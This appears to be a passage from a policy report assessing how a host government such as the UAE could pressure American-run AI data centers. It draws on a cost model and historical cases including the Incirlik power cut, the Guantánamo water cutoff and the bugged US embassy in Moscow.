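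An American operator could follow that advice by building its own power plant, but on-site generation is expensive, and it is hard to supply gigawatt loads this way. The arrangement in Abu Dhabi may come closer to the economists' solution. The host state's companies supply the power, and the state also controls the company that owns the buildings and probably the chips, so a power cut would idle its own company's equipment.

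### Hubs and chokepoints

A government can also gain power from its position in an international network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, which states can use in two ways. They can collect information that passes through a hub (the "panopticon effect"), or limit or penalize others' use of it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give orders to whoever runs it.

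SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, had about 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT messages and cut banks off from the service. The US government could also collect enormous amounts of internet data through American companies, but it had no institutions for making those companies shut other countries out.

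Abu Dhabi easily meets the institutional condition. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI infrastructure. They could presumably use the same authority to give a particular site the lowest priority.

It is much less clear that the campus is a hub. The Carnegie Endowment cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centers will draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Stargate UAE would account for less than 1 percent of that, and the full campus for less than 5 percent. Farrell and Newman note that even the international oil market has too many suppliers to have a single point of control.

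Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment compare countries that host AI computing to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of world supply could give a host influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. This seems right only when the market is tight, because customers could otherwise move to spare capacity elsewhere. Brookings warns that if training clusters became concentrated abroad, hosts would have "structural leverage" over American decisions during a crisis, because relocating the clusters would be slow and costly.

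For now, the hubs of the AI industry are its chip designers, chip factories and leading model developers, and most of them are in the United States or allied countries. Washington therefore has more power than Abu Dhabi under Farrell and Newman's theory. The host's power is closer to an older kind of leverage, in which one party depends on another for something it can't readily replace. Farrell and Newman distinguish this kind from their own subject.

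### A model of the threat

Suppose the host threatens to cut the power unless the operator accepts a demand. The operator has to compare the cost of giving in with the loss it expects from refusing:

**The operator gives in if p × L > D.**

- D is the cost of the demand, including any further demands that a concession would invite.
- L is the operator's loss if the host carries out the threat.
- p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the host will do so.

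If the operator refuses, the host has to decide whether to go ahead. Its threat is credible only if acting would cost it less than backing down:

**The host acts if K + q × (R + S) < B.**

- K is the host's immediate loss, such as idle equipment, unpaid rent and unsold electricity.
- R is the cost of retaliation by the operator or Washington.
- S is the damage to the host's reputation with other investors, measured by the future projects they would cancel, move elsewhere or accept only on better terms.
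- q is the chance that Washington and those investors become convinced that the host acted deliberately.
- B is the cost of backing down. It includes whatever the host still hoped to win by acting, as well as lost standing at home and the weakness of its next threat.

The two comparisons are linked, because an operator that knows the host would lose heavily by acting will set p close to zero. The model leaves out accidents and divided governments, either of which can cause a power cut that the host's leaders did not choose.

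Reputation restrains a host much as Klein and colleagues say it restrains a company. A company keeps an agreement it could profit from breaking when the future business it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain. Reputation restrains a growing company more than a shrinking one, because the growing company has more future business to lose. A host that hopes to add another four gigawatts is in a similar position to the growing company.

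### The cost of a week's stoppage

Spread evenly over an assumed five-year life, the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI projects for the full 1-gigawatt cluster comes to about $20.8 million a day, or $145 million for a week's stoppage. A three-year life would raise the weekly figure to $242 million, and a six-year life would lower it to $121 million.

This method gives the cost of idle equipment but leaves out most of the lost business. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a 100-megawatt facility with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. At that rate, a one-gigawatt facility would bring in about $460 million a week. The loss would be somewhat lower, since the operator would save on electricity and could move some users to other sites.

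Who bears the loss depends on who owns the equipment and whether the tenant keeps paying rent during an outage, neither of which is public. The table divides the $460 million under three possible arrangements, assuming that rent just covers the cost of the capital. It uses a Bank of America estimate, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data center's capital cost.

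| Arrangement | Loss to the host's side | Loss to the American side |
|---|---|---|
| G42 owns the buildings and chips; rent stops | $145 million | $315 million |
| G42 owns the buildings and chips; rent continues | Mainly unsold electricity | $460 million |
| G42 owns the buildings, Oracle owns the chips; building rent stops | $29 million | $431 million |

The terms for rent during an outage could matter as much as ownership. If OpenAI and Oracle have to pay rent whatever the cause of the outage, the host can stop the cluster without losing that income. If rent stops when the power does, G42 starts losing money the same day.

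Under the first arrangement, an operator facing a demand that would cost it $100 million should give in to avoid a one-week stoppage only if it sees at least a 32 percent chance that the host will carry out the threat. For a four-week stoppage, with $1.26 billion at stake, an 8 percent chance would be enough. But four weeks would cost the host's side about $580 million in idle capital, before any retaliation, to win a concession worth perhaps a sixth of that. A host that cared only about money would be unlikely to carry out the threat, and the operator would know that.

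Political demands are different because B can be far larger than any commercial gain. But OpenAI and Oracle would suffer the loss, while only the American government could approve an arms sale or drop a sanction. Losing a few hundred million dollars a week would hurt a company but matter little to Washington, so the threat would work mainly if the companies lobbied hard or if the site was doing something the government badly needed.

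The host also has much less leverage today than it may have later. On the same five-year basis, idling the first 200 megawatts would cost about $29 million a week, and the buildings are still being commissioned.

A slow permit could cost more than a short blackout. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a three-month delay in opening a 100-megawatt American data center reduces its lifetime value by about $178 million. At that rate, the same delay to the 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE still to be built would lose roughly $1.4 billion, about three times the revenue lost in a one-week stoppage of the whole cluster. This is a crude extrapolation from an American site. The host's companies would share the loss, but their share might be fairly small because chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an unfinished hall has little idle equipment.

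### What the Americans could do in return

The Americans can also put pressure on the host, most obviously through the supply of chips. If the 100,000 chips a year in Epoch AI's estimate drew as much power as Nvidia's GB300, each year's supply would use a little under 200 megawatts, and reaching the full gigawatt would take about five years. Epoch AI projects completion in January 2028, which implies faster deliveries or chips that use more power. Either way, the host needs shipments to continue, and later it will need replacements. The July 2026 exemption made these shipments easier, but Washington could withdraw it.

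The operator and its suppliers can apply slower pressure by withholding replacement parts and software updates. The cluster would keep running for a while, then lose capacity as components failed, and its models would fall behind newer ones. This would hurt Emirati agencies that had come to rely on the site, but it would matter little in the first week of a dispute.

Remote shutdown is often of limited use against a host. An operator that holds the administrator accounts can stop the machines and erase the models, which would make seizing the site less rewarding. But threatening a shutdown can't deter the host from cutting the power, since that would stop the machines anyway. The shutdown command also has to reach the cluster over cables that the host may control, unless the operator has programmed the machines to shut down when they lose contact.

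American military protection is worth far more to the UAE than any data center. Iran struck two Amazon data centers there in March 2026 and has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. But an American threat to withdraw that protection must also be credible. The United States has its own reasons for keeping forces in the Gulf, and would be very unlikely to withdraw air defenses over a minor dispute such as a late substation permit.

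The Emirati investments in America work somewhat like the bond in the economists' account, because American courts and regulators will have power over whatever the UAE builds there under its matching commitment. Klein and colleagues describe similar reciprocal business between companies, in which the threat of ending the relationship restrains both sides. Freezing a friendly state's assets would alarm other foreign investors, so a threat to freeze them is also believable only after a serious breach.

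Most of these responses suit an open cut-off. Everyone would know the host was responsible, so q would be close to 1 and the host would face full retaliation and damage to its reputation. A quiet delay in a permit, visa or customs clearance is harder to punish. The operator may be certain that the delay is deliberate, but it has to convince officials and other investors who have seen plenty of ordinary delays. Even if it succeeds, a heavy penalty would look out of proportion. The host is safer this way but can't state its demand openly. It has to hint at what it wants clearly enough for the operator to understand, but not so clearly that the operator can prove it.

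A host that gains access covertly makes no demand, so it has no threat to carry out or back down from. It keeps the power on and loses no rent. It only has to weigh the value of what it might learn against q × (R + S), where q is now its own estimate of the chance of getting caught. If the host puts that chance at 1 percent, a $10 billion penalty deters it no more than a certain loss of $100 million. Better inspection might raise the chance to 50 percent, which would deter the host as much as a penalty fifty times larger, and Washington would find it hard to increase the penalty that much.

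### When mutual dependence fails

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that economic ties usually make coercion less effective because they create vulnerabilities on both sides. Nye later argued that states are also less likely to launch cyberattacks that would damage themselves. Farrell and Newman reject the general claim because network hubs leave some states much more exposed than others. At a single site, however, Keohane and Nye's argument is fairly strong. A host that cut off the site would idle its own equipment, endanger its chip supply and frighten investors it still wants to attract. The weak record of the obsolescing bargain in high-technology industries also supports their argument, as does the absence of any known case of a host cutting off an American-run AI campus.

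The argument depends on both sides expecting the relationship to continue. A partner that knows the current deal is the last has no future business to protect, so it has a strong incentive to cheat. Klein and colleagues call this the last-period problem. If both sides can see the end coming, trust can break down well before it arrives.

A host that expects to lose its chip licenses anyway is in this position. Cutting the power no longer puts the licenses at risk, so R shrinks. Washington's threat to revoke licenses therefore restrains a host only while the host believes that good behavior will save them. Washington could unintentionally remove much of this restraint by announcing sanctions in advance or by imposing a tax that made overseas data centers unprofitable.

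War can similarly reduce how much a host has to lose by frightening investors, if they are already leaving. The Carnegie Endowment ranked ten countries by the returns on a 100-megawatt data center, and the UAE came first before accounting for the conflict with Iran. In a prolonged-war scenario with a one-year construction delay and costly insurance, it fell to sixth, with returns 7.8 percent below those in the United States. An enemy could also threaten to keep bombing the host until it shut the American site down, a possibility the two-player model omits. The host might then prefer angering the operator to enduring more bombing.

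In a regime crisis, the people giving orders may care much more about their immediate survival than about investment in five years' time. They may not be thinking about the Americans, as when Turkish authorities cut commercial power to Incirlik air base after the failed coup of 2016. Abu Dhabi has some protection against a milder version of this problem, in which officials order a cut and someone else bears the loss. Because Sheikh Tahnoon has roles in both national security and G42, he would feel both the political benefit and the commercial loss. That protection would disappear if another faction took over the security services.

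A larger quarrel between the two governments could weaken the restraint on the host more gradually. If Washington had already frozen Emirati assets and stopped arms deliveries over another issue, it would have used most of the penalties that deter the host from interfering with the data center. The host could then cut the power with little further retaliation to fear, perhaps intending to restore it as part of a wider settlement.

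Even when both sides still have a great deal to lose, they may misjudge each other. In the model that Klein and colleagues use, one party cheats when it sees more to gain from cheating than the other expected. An American company might assume that no Emirati official would risk $37.9 billion of equipment over a diplomatic slight, while the official assumes that the company will give in by the second day and the equipment will be running again by the third.

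## When hosts cut power, water or access to American bases

American military bases abroad have a long record of serious disputes with their hosts, while American data centers have almost none. In both cases, Americans run the equipment while the host government controls the surrounding land and often supplies electricity, water and workers. Cuba cut off the water to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in 1964, and Turkey cut the power to Incirlik Air Base in 2016. More often, hosts have kept the utilities on but restricted what the Americans could do from a base or told them to leave.

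### Incirlik, 2016

Incirlik is in southern Turkey, less than 80 miles from the Syrian border. Turkey owns and operates the base and keeps its own air wing there. In July 2016 American aircraft were flying from it to bomb the Islamic State in Syria and Iraq.

On the night of Friday, July 15, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkish authorities cut commercial power to Incirlik at about 7:30 the next morning, according to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper that covers the American military. They also closed the airspace that day and sealed off the base for several hours, WGBH reported in *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017). The airspace reopened on Sunday, around the time the authorities detained Bekir Ercan Van, a senior Turkish commander at the base, over his alleged part in the coup attempt. Commercial power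 stayed off until Friday, July 22.

The base had generators but too little reserve fuel to run everything. Buildings that the missions did not need went dark, and airmen slept on cots at their workplaces, the only places with air conditioning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage*. Fuel crews drove diesel from generator to generator around the clock. Rumbaugh's *39th LRS fuels mission* (2016) recounts that after two days the crews began to worry about how much was left in the storage tanks, and the Air Force flew in about 5,500 gallons on a C-5M, its largest transport plane. Other flights brought more generators and packaged meals. Four days into the outage, European Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, said the base did not need to ration food or water.

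The outage also exposed smaller weaknesses. Several of the relay stations that carry the base's phone and computer traffic had generator trouble, and one had no generator, according to Rumbaugh's *39th CS keeps comm channels open* (2016). A lockdown kept employees who lived off the base from getting to work, and contractors were missing too. The Air Force sent more than 50 people from its other bases in Europe to help keep the generators and water treatment plant running, according to Sanders's *USAFE Airmen integrate, coordinate continuing 39th ABW missions* (2016).

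Officials disagreed somewhat about the effect on operations. On July 17 the Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, said that base operations "have not been affected". Two days later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight Operations Resume at Incirlik, Diyarbakir* (2016) quoted a defense official who called flights "intermittent" for several days after the coup attempt. The coalition's spokesman, Colonel Christopher Garver, said the "impact on the ground was exceedingly minimal" because aircraft from other bases took over the missions, refueling more on the way (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*). The closed airspace probably disrupted flights more than the power cut did, since the base could launch aircraft on generator power once Turkey let them fly.

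Official accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. The U.S. Air Force's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base* dates it from July 16 to July 22, which is six days. Each article in the base's series on the outage opens by referring to an "eight day" outage, but several then put it at six days and one at a week. The eight-day figure may come from counting every calendar date from the coup attempt to the restoration. Six is the better number because Stars and Stripes gives the time of day when the power was cut.

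### Coercion or a by-product of the coup

The initial cut has a convincing domestic explanation. During the coup attempt, two Turkish F-16s had locked their radars on Erdoğan's plane, and the government closed the airspace to all military aircraft, including its own. NBC News' *Incirlik Air Base* reported that Turkish commanders there were accused of letting at least one tanker refuel the plotters' jets. The government did not know which of its pilots were loyal, so it had good reason to immobilize the base even though American forces were also using it.

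The five-day delay in restoring power after the airspace reopened is harder to explain. During that time Erdoğan was demanding that Washington hand over Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania whom Turkey accused of masterminding the coup. Turkey gave no public reason for the delay. Cook referred reporters to the Turks, and the Turkish foreign ministry did not immediately respond to Stars and Stripes. The Associated Press' *Base in Turkey used for US-led missions still without power* reported that American officials did not know when or whether the power would return. Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* noted that other officials had told CNN the military was doing "prudent planning" in case it had to move operations elsewhere.

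No public evidence ties the outage to the extradition demand, and Turkey restored the power without getting Gülen. The cut was most likely a by-product of the coup. Someone in Ankara may then have seen an advantage in restoring power slowly, but that is a guess. If Turkey did use the outage as pressure, it could deny doing so, and deniable pressure is the hardest kind to punish.

### Guantánamo, 1964

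On February 6, 1964, Cuba shut off the water to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay to press for the release of 36 fishermen. The US Coast Guard had seized their four Cuban boats four days earlier, less than two miles off an island in the Dry Tortugas, Florida. President Lyndon Johnson's only comment on the seizure was that it "doesn't amount to much one way or the other", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the incident. Fidel Castro offered to run the water for an hour a day on humanitarian grounds, but the base commander, Rear Admiral John Bulkeley, refused, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Dry Pipes, Liberated Water, and Struggles for Legitimacy*.

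American officials had expected the water cut. After visiting the base the previous October, a White House aide named Chase warned that a cut would have "great nuisance value" and cost Cuba only about $180,000 a year in lost earnings (Chase, *Memorandum from Chase to McGeorge Bundy, October 4*). The Navy already had a plan to bring water by tanker. When the cut came, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Johnson that the military was "in no trouble" but that politically it was "dynamite" (Miller Center, *I Think It's Dynamite*).

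The base normally used about 2 million gallons a day and had 14 million in storage, enough for a week. Rationing stretched that supply by limiting homes to three separate hours of water a day. Over the next seven months, two Navy tankers carried 293 million gallons from Florida, an average of about 1.3 million a day. The Navy also took apart a desalination plant in California, shipped it to Cuba and had it producing water by July 26. A third unit began running in December, ten months after the cut, and brought capacity to 2.25 million gallons a day. The project cost $10 million (roughly $100 million in today's money), according to *The 1964 Water Crisis*, a chapter of the base's history.

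The White House complained that Castro's government had broken Cuba's 1938 agreement to supply the water, which the two countries reaffirmed in 1947 and Castro himself supported in 1958 (Johnson, *White House Statement Declaring United States Determination To Guarantee the Security*, 1964). The agreement evidently did little to restrain a hostile government with a grievance.

Johnson also ordered the base to reduce its Cuban workforce, though he worried aloud that people would call it cruel to fire workers who had been loyal for generations. The base eventually dismissed more than 2,000. Chase had estimated that their wages brought Cuba about $4.5 million a year in foreign exchange, 25 times what it earned from selling water to the base. In the bargaining model, this means retaliation cost the host far more than the lost water sales did. Castro may have accepted this loss, since he had already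 stopped Cubans from taking new jobs at the base.

Castro does not seem to have gained much by cutting off the water. A court fined the fishermen and sent them home, but Florida officials had asked to prosecute them three days before the cutoff. Castro also permanently lost the water supply as leverage. On February 17, Bulkeley had sections of the pipe removed in front of reporters to disprove a Cuban claim that the base was stealing water. Time reported in *Cuba* that the Navy would not use Cuban water even if Castro turned it back on.

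### Evictions and restrictions

Hosts have also expelled American forces without cutting power or water. Uzbekistan let American forces use the Karshi-Khanabad air base for the war in Afghanistan from 2001. After the United States criticized the killing of protesters in Andijan in May 2005, the Uzbek government gave the Americans 180 days to leave, and they left by November. In March 2024, the officers who had seized power in Niger the year before revoked the country's military agreement with the United States. American troops finished leaving in September and gave up a drone base at Agadez that had cost about $110 million.

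In both countries the Americans had months to remove their equipment. An AI company facing eviction would especially need that time, because its chips are worth much more than its building and would be useful elsewhere. But the host might not let the company remove the chips if the host owns them, as G42 probably does at Stargate UAE.

During the 2026 war with Iran, at least two Gulf hosts restricted the use of American bases. On May 3, after a ceasefire, President Trump announced Project Freedom, an operation to get ships through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed. Saudi Arabia suspended American access to its airspace and to Prince Sultan Air Base, and Kuwait imposed similar limits, according to Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access to airspace* (2026). Holliday reported in *Saudi Arabia Blocked Trump's Effort to Open the Strait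 of Hormuz* (2026) that more than 100 American aircraft were taking off when the Saudis refused access. Trump halted the operation on May 5, and by May 7 both countries had lifted their restrictions.

The Saudi ban may have been narrower than it first appeared. Two Saudi sources told AFP that it covered only the Hormuz operation and that other American flights could continue (*Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation*, 2026).

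Accounts also differ over who gave way. CSIS's *How the Iran War Weighs on the U.S.-Saudi Partnership* reports that the United States abandoned the operation and Saudi Arabia then restored access. According to The Jerusalem Post, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Riyadh backed down after the White House threatened to withhold interceptors that Saudi Arabia needed against Iranian missiles and drones. These accounts could both be true, since Saudi Arabia got the operation stopped and Washington regained access. If the officials are right, Washington was willing to put a host's air defense at risk over a major military operation, but it would be much less likely to do so over a dispute about a company's power bill.

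CSIS attributes the Saudi refusal to fear of Iranian retaliation. The refusal is the closest real example of an enemy's threats leading a host to restrict the Americans on its soil. IBTimes UK's *Major Setback for US* (2026), a weaker source, reports that the UAE also refused in mid-May to let American forces use its territory for strikes on Iran.

The Gulf states' positions shifted as the war went on. By the end of July Saudi Arabia had publicly joined the fighting, according to *U.S.-Iran conflict enters new phase as Saudi Arabia helps hit proxies* (Amiri, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In August the UAE announced it was cutting economic ties with Iran. Within hours Iran's armed forces warned Gulf countries not to help the American military (Al-Monitor, *Iran warns Gulf countries against helping US after UAE cuts trade ties*, 2026).

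### Quarrels in which the power stayed on

A list of cut-offs makes them look more common than they are, because nobody lists the disputes in which the host left the supply alone. The base at Guantánamo, for example, had drawn Cuban water since 1939, and its own history describes the 1964 cut as the first deliberate one. Cuba therefore kept the water on during the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 and the missile crisis in 1962, when the two countries were much closer to war than in the 1964 dispute over four fishing boats. That is one cut in 25 years, or one in about five years counting from when Castro took power. Neither rate is easy to apply to a friendly host such as the UAE.

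Turkey had serious disputes with Washington before and after 2016, but there is no public record of another long power cut at Incirlik. Turkey rejected early American requests to fly combat missions against the Islamic State from the base, then agreed in 2015 after a series of terrorist attacks. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter program for buying Russian air defenses, and Erdoğan publicly raised the possibility of closing Incirlik. The reported Saudi and Kuwaiti restrictions of May 2026 likewise applied to bases and airspace, not to electricity or water.

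*Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of the years 1945 to 2014, is the best attempt to count access problems systematically. It found that hosts approved 90 percent of formal American requests to use bases for particular operations, and concluded that people often overstate the threat to access. It also warned that this figure can mislead, because American officials may not ask when they expect a refusal. The figure also measures only permission for military operations, not how often hosts interfered with utilities.

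Some cases missing from the public record would make hosts look more dangerous. A government that gets what it wants by hinting at a power cut never has to carry one out, so a successful threat may never become public. The known cut-offs therefore probably overrepresent failed threats and cuts that were never meant as threats, which makes Castro's poor results weak evidence that this kind of coercion generally fails.

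Pettyjohn and Kavanagh also found large differences between hosts. Countries whose elites strongly support the relationship with the United States were the least likely to evict American forces or restrict their peacetime rights, while countries that hosted them mainly for compensation were the most likely. The UAE does not clearly belong to either group. It has hosted American forces for decades, but the campus agreement is largely an exchange of investment and security promises for chips.

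### What carries over to a data center

A host can cut a supply abruptly whether it is an ally, as at Incirlik, or an enemy, as at Guantánamo. The Americans kept working at both bases because they had stored supplies and could bring in more. Incirlik was also missing contractors and had a relay station without a generator. Both problems would have close equivalents at a data center, where one neglected pump or network cabinet can undermine an otherwise sound backup plan.

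A company has a weaker legal position than a visiting military. A status-of-forces agreement between the two governments usually settles which country's courts can try visiting troops, and often how they bring in supplies, so a dispute over a base is between governments from the start. Engineers at a commercial data center normally depend on ordinary visas and customs clearance, and their employer has to persuade Washington to get involved. The two governments could write similar protections for a data center, though the broken water agreement at Guantánamo suggests that these would help least when relations were worst.

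Bases also have troops inside the fence. American security forces at Incirlik guarded every section day and night during the outage, according to Nieves Camacho's *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik* (2016). Turkey could switch off the electricity, but to force its way into the American areas it would have had to confront an ally's armed troops. A base commander could refuse an "emergency inspection" after a power cut, but a data center's private guards could not lawfully keep out local police who came to carry one out.

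Resupply worked at both bases partly because of their locations. Cuba could not stop the US Navy from using Guantánamo's harbor. Aircraft could reach Incirlik's runway, but only after Turkey reopened the airspace. The fuel crews started worrying about their tanks after two days of nonstop fueling, so a longer closure might have forced a much harder choice. A data center normally has neither a port nor a runway, and its diesel arrives on roads that the host controls.

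The biggest difference between a base and a data center is the amount of electricity they need. In 1964 Guantánamo was installing two generators with a capacity of 15 megawatts to supply the base. The first phase of Stargate UAE is 13 times that size, and the full cluster would be 67 times. The C-5M's load of diesel would run the first phase for less than half an hour, at a typical 70 gallons an hour per megawatt. A base can also leave its offices and living quarters dark to save fuel, whereas most of a data center's power goes to computing and the cooling it needs.

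An operator that wanted to follow Guantánamo's example would have to build its own power plant. Al Dhafra, the 1-gigawatt gas plant for Abu Dhabi's data centers, costs about ten times as much as Guantánamo's desalination project did in today's money. The operator would still depend on the host's gas pipelines, whereas the base took its new water from the sea, which Cuba could not shut off.

Moving the work elsewhere is more promising, at least for inference. The coalition barely missed Incirlik because it had other airfields within range.

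A host also has less precise control over a data center than over an air base. Saudi Arabia could reportedly refuse the Hormuz operation while allowing other American flights because it knew what the aircraft were for. A government that objected to one customer at an AI campus, such as the American military, could not cut power to that customer alone at the substation. It would have to persuade the operator to drop the customer or cut power to everyone on that connection, including its own agencies.

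## How Soviet builders bugged the American embassy in Moscow

Unlike a power cut, a listening device may stay hidden for decades. The best-documented attempt to hide such devices was at the new American embassy in Moscow. Soviet workers began building it in 1979 and hid eavesdropping equipment in the concrete and steel of the chancery, the main office building. American officials stopped the work in 1985, before any diplomats had moved in, and the chancery did not open until 2000.

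### The 1972 agreement

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies. The Americans got a free 85-year lease on 10 acres in central Moscow, and the Soviets got the same terms for 12 acres on Mount Alto, a hill in Washington, according to *American Embassy Moscow*, a short history by the U.S. Embassy there. The two governments then argued for more than three years over who would build the embassies.

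The agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed on December 4, 1972, divided the work on each eight-story chancery. The host country would do the site work and build the foundation and structure with its own materials. For the building's other systems, the owner would choose the materials and supervise, but the host's workers would install them. The owner had full control only over the interior finishing of the top four floors. In Moscow, the Americans could therefore control the surfaces of their most sensitive rooms, but the Soviets supplied the columns and floor slabs. Both countries also had to move into their chanceries at the same time.

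In *Embassy Moscow*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, examined why Washington had accepted these terms. He found three reasons in internal State Department documents: bringing American workers to Moscow would have given Soviet workers the same right in Washington, Soviet labor might be cheaper, and the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in the city. Hyde also blamed the Nixon administration's eagerness for better relations with Moscow.

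The United States then gave up part of its leverage by letting the Soviets start building on Mount Alto in March 1977. By the time the State Department signed a construction contract in 1979, the Soviet apartments in Washington were nearly complete and diplomats could move in. The contract allowed the department only nine supervisors at the Moscow site, and sometimes as few as five were there.

### Why the concrete escaped inspection

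When builders pour concrete on site, an inspector can examine the steel reinforcing bars beforehand and watch the pour. In Moscow, Soviet factories cast many of the structural parts with no Americans supervising and delivered them finished, so an inspector at the site could see only the outside.

The Soviets did not accept such conditions in Washington. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compared the two sites:

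| | Soviet site in Washington | American site in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site only | Included parts cast off site without American supervision |
| Materials | Soviets inspected everything and often stopped work over questions | Americans inspected less strictly and put the schedule first |
| Supervision | About 30 people watching 100 workers | 20 to 30 Navy Seabees (construction troops) watching 600 to 800 workers |
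| Plans | Rooms generally marked only as an "office area" | Almost every office identified by name |
| Site security | Enforced badge checks, tight perimeter and many cameras | No effective badge checks; "mishaps" soon disabled the sensors and cameras |

Each Soviet supervisor watched about three workers, while each Seabee watched 20 to 40. The Seabees were probably separate from the nine supervisors in Hyde's account.

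The Soviets had reason to be careful because the United States had tried to bug the apartments on Mount Alto in 1979, according to John Carl Warnecke, an architect who helped design the complex (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The Soviets found the devices, took apart sections of their chancery and X-rayed "each inch of steel" before putting it up. They also refused any materials made off site. Both governments thus tried to exploit their position as host. The Soviet precautions evidently caught some devices, but the public record doesn't show whether they caught all of them.

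### Six years of warnings

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence referred to "clear warnings as early as 1979" that the Soviets were bugging the building. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges Demolition of U.S. Chancery* reported that State Department officials had known about the bugging since construction began. The committee dated the intelligence agencies' indications of bugging to 1982, so the earliest warnings may have concerned Soviet plans more than detected devices.

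In 1980 Victor Sheymov, a defector from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, urged American officials to stop construction. According to Hyde, Sheymov warned that the KGB would hide devices in the concrete and steel beams, and that it would tunnel to the foundation, from which it could later send listening and video equipment up to the top floor. More devices would arrive in furniture and office equipment. *Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that a team from the National Security Agency, which protects the government's communications, found the chancery "honeycombed with insecurities" in 1982. This was the Americans' first independent confirmation. Construction continued until August 17, 1985, when the American project director told the Soviet contractor to stop, with the chancery 65 percent complete.

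Officials let the work continue partly because they believed they could neutralize any devices they found. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary and CIA director who reviewed the project in 1987, told the Senate that this belief came from experience in earlier years, when the Soviets were far enough behind for Americans to find and neutralize their devices. By the 1980s the gap had closed. The Los Angeles Times' *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy* reported that Schlesinger said in Moscow in June 1987 that X-rays could not reveal the new devices and that inspectors had discovered them only with a different kind of detector, which he did not identify.

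Hyde thought officials should have known better. In 1952, technicians had found a microphone inside a carved American seal that had hung in the ambassador's residence for years. It worked only when a beam from outside the building activated it, and ordinary detectors had missed it. Anyone who plans to find bugs later faces the same problem, because a search that finds nothing can mean either that there are no devices or that the detectors cannot find them. Hyde also cited claims that the State Department wanted to avoid a diplomatic row and a long wait for its new offices. He concluded that overconfidence and reluctance were probably both to blame.

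After the stoppage, inspection teams worked around the clock in silence, often without light or heat. They found devices at the joints between steel beams, and they found reinforcing bars that the Soviets had altered to work as transmitters. Workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse metal detectors and electronic scanners. *Tiny U.S. Embassy 'Bugs' Called Decoys for Big Ones*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited unnamed intelligence sources who said the Soviets had designed whole pillars and floors as listening devices and planted hundreds of small bugs as decoys. That claim is hard to judge because the technical details were classified, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the system would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible, to counter fully".

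### What to do with a bugged building

By 1987 the government had spent $23 million of the chancery's $65 million budget. The Senate committee wanted to demolish the building and start again. Schlesinger recommended replacing only the top three floors and perhaps adding an annex for the most sensitive work.

Hyde gave the estimates for the main options as they stood in 1990, though he warned that they were unreliable because costs depended on Soviet cooperation:

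- Replacing the top three floors would cost $202 million.
- Replacing the top five floors would cost $225 million.
- Tearing the building down and rebuilding on the same foundation would cost $270 million.
- Finishing the existing building and adding a secure annex might cost $320 million to $350 million.

The Americans still needed Soviet consent to bring in construction workers. The Soviets also said that local utilities could not support both the existing building and another large one, so the United States would have to pay for an upgrade and perhaps wait for it. The United States retaliated by keeping the Soviets out of their chancery on Mount Alto, which left each country with an empty building.

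President Reagan decided in October 1988 to tear down the chancery, but his successor's administration studied the question again and Congress could not agree on a plan. In 1991 the State Department proposed a cheaper design it called the "top hat", which would add secure floors on top of the bugged ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Three New Stories for U.S. Embassy in Moscow Urged* (1991) reported that American workers would build them with American materials.

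In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans for the bugging system and a case of the devices. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Strauss replied that people would assume Bakatin had kept back a quarter of them. Bakatin may well have been sincere, but the Americans had no way to check that the plans were complete.

The Soviet Union dissolved that month. In June 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans finish the chancery with their own materials and design. Congress set aside $240 million and released it in 1994. In January 1997 contractors with top secret clearances began demolishing the building down to the sixth-floor slab. They then added four floors and a penthouse. Armed American guards escorted materials and furniture into Russia from Finland. The State Department declared the building ready for use on May 5, 2000. Air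 & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at more than $370 million.

The new design let diplomats use the lower floors for public business and keep sensitive work upstairs, in rooms whose structure Americans had built, so no one had to find every bug.

### American rules for secure rooms abroad

The United States now has detailed rules for building sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms in which officials handle its most closely held intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires all of the intelligence agencies' SCIFs to meet uniform standards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the practical instructions.

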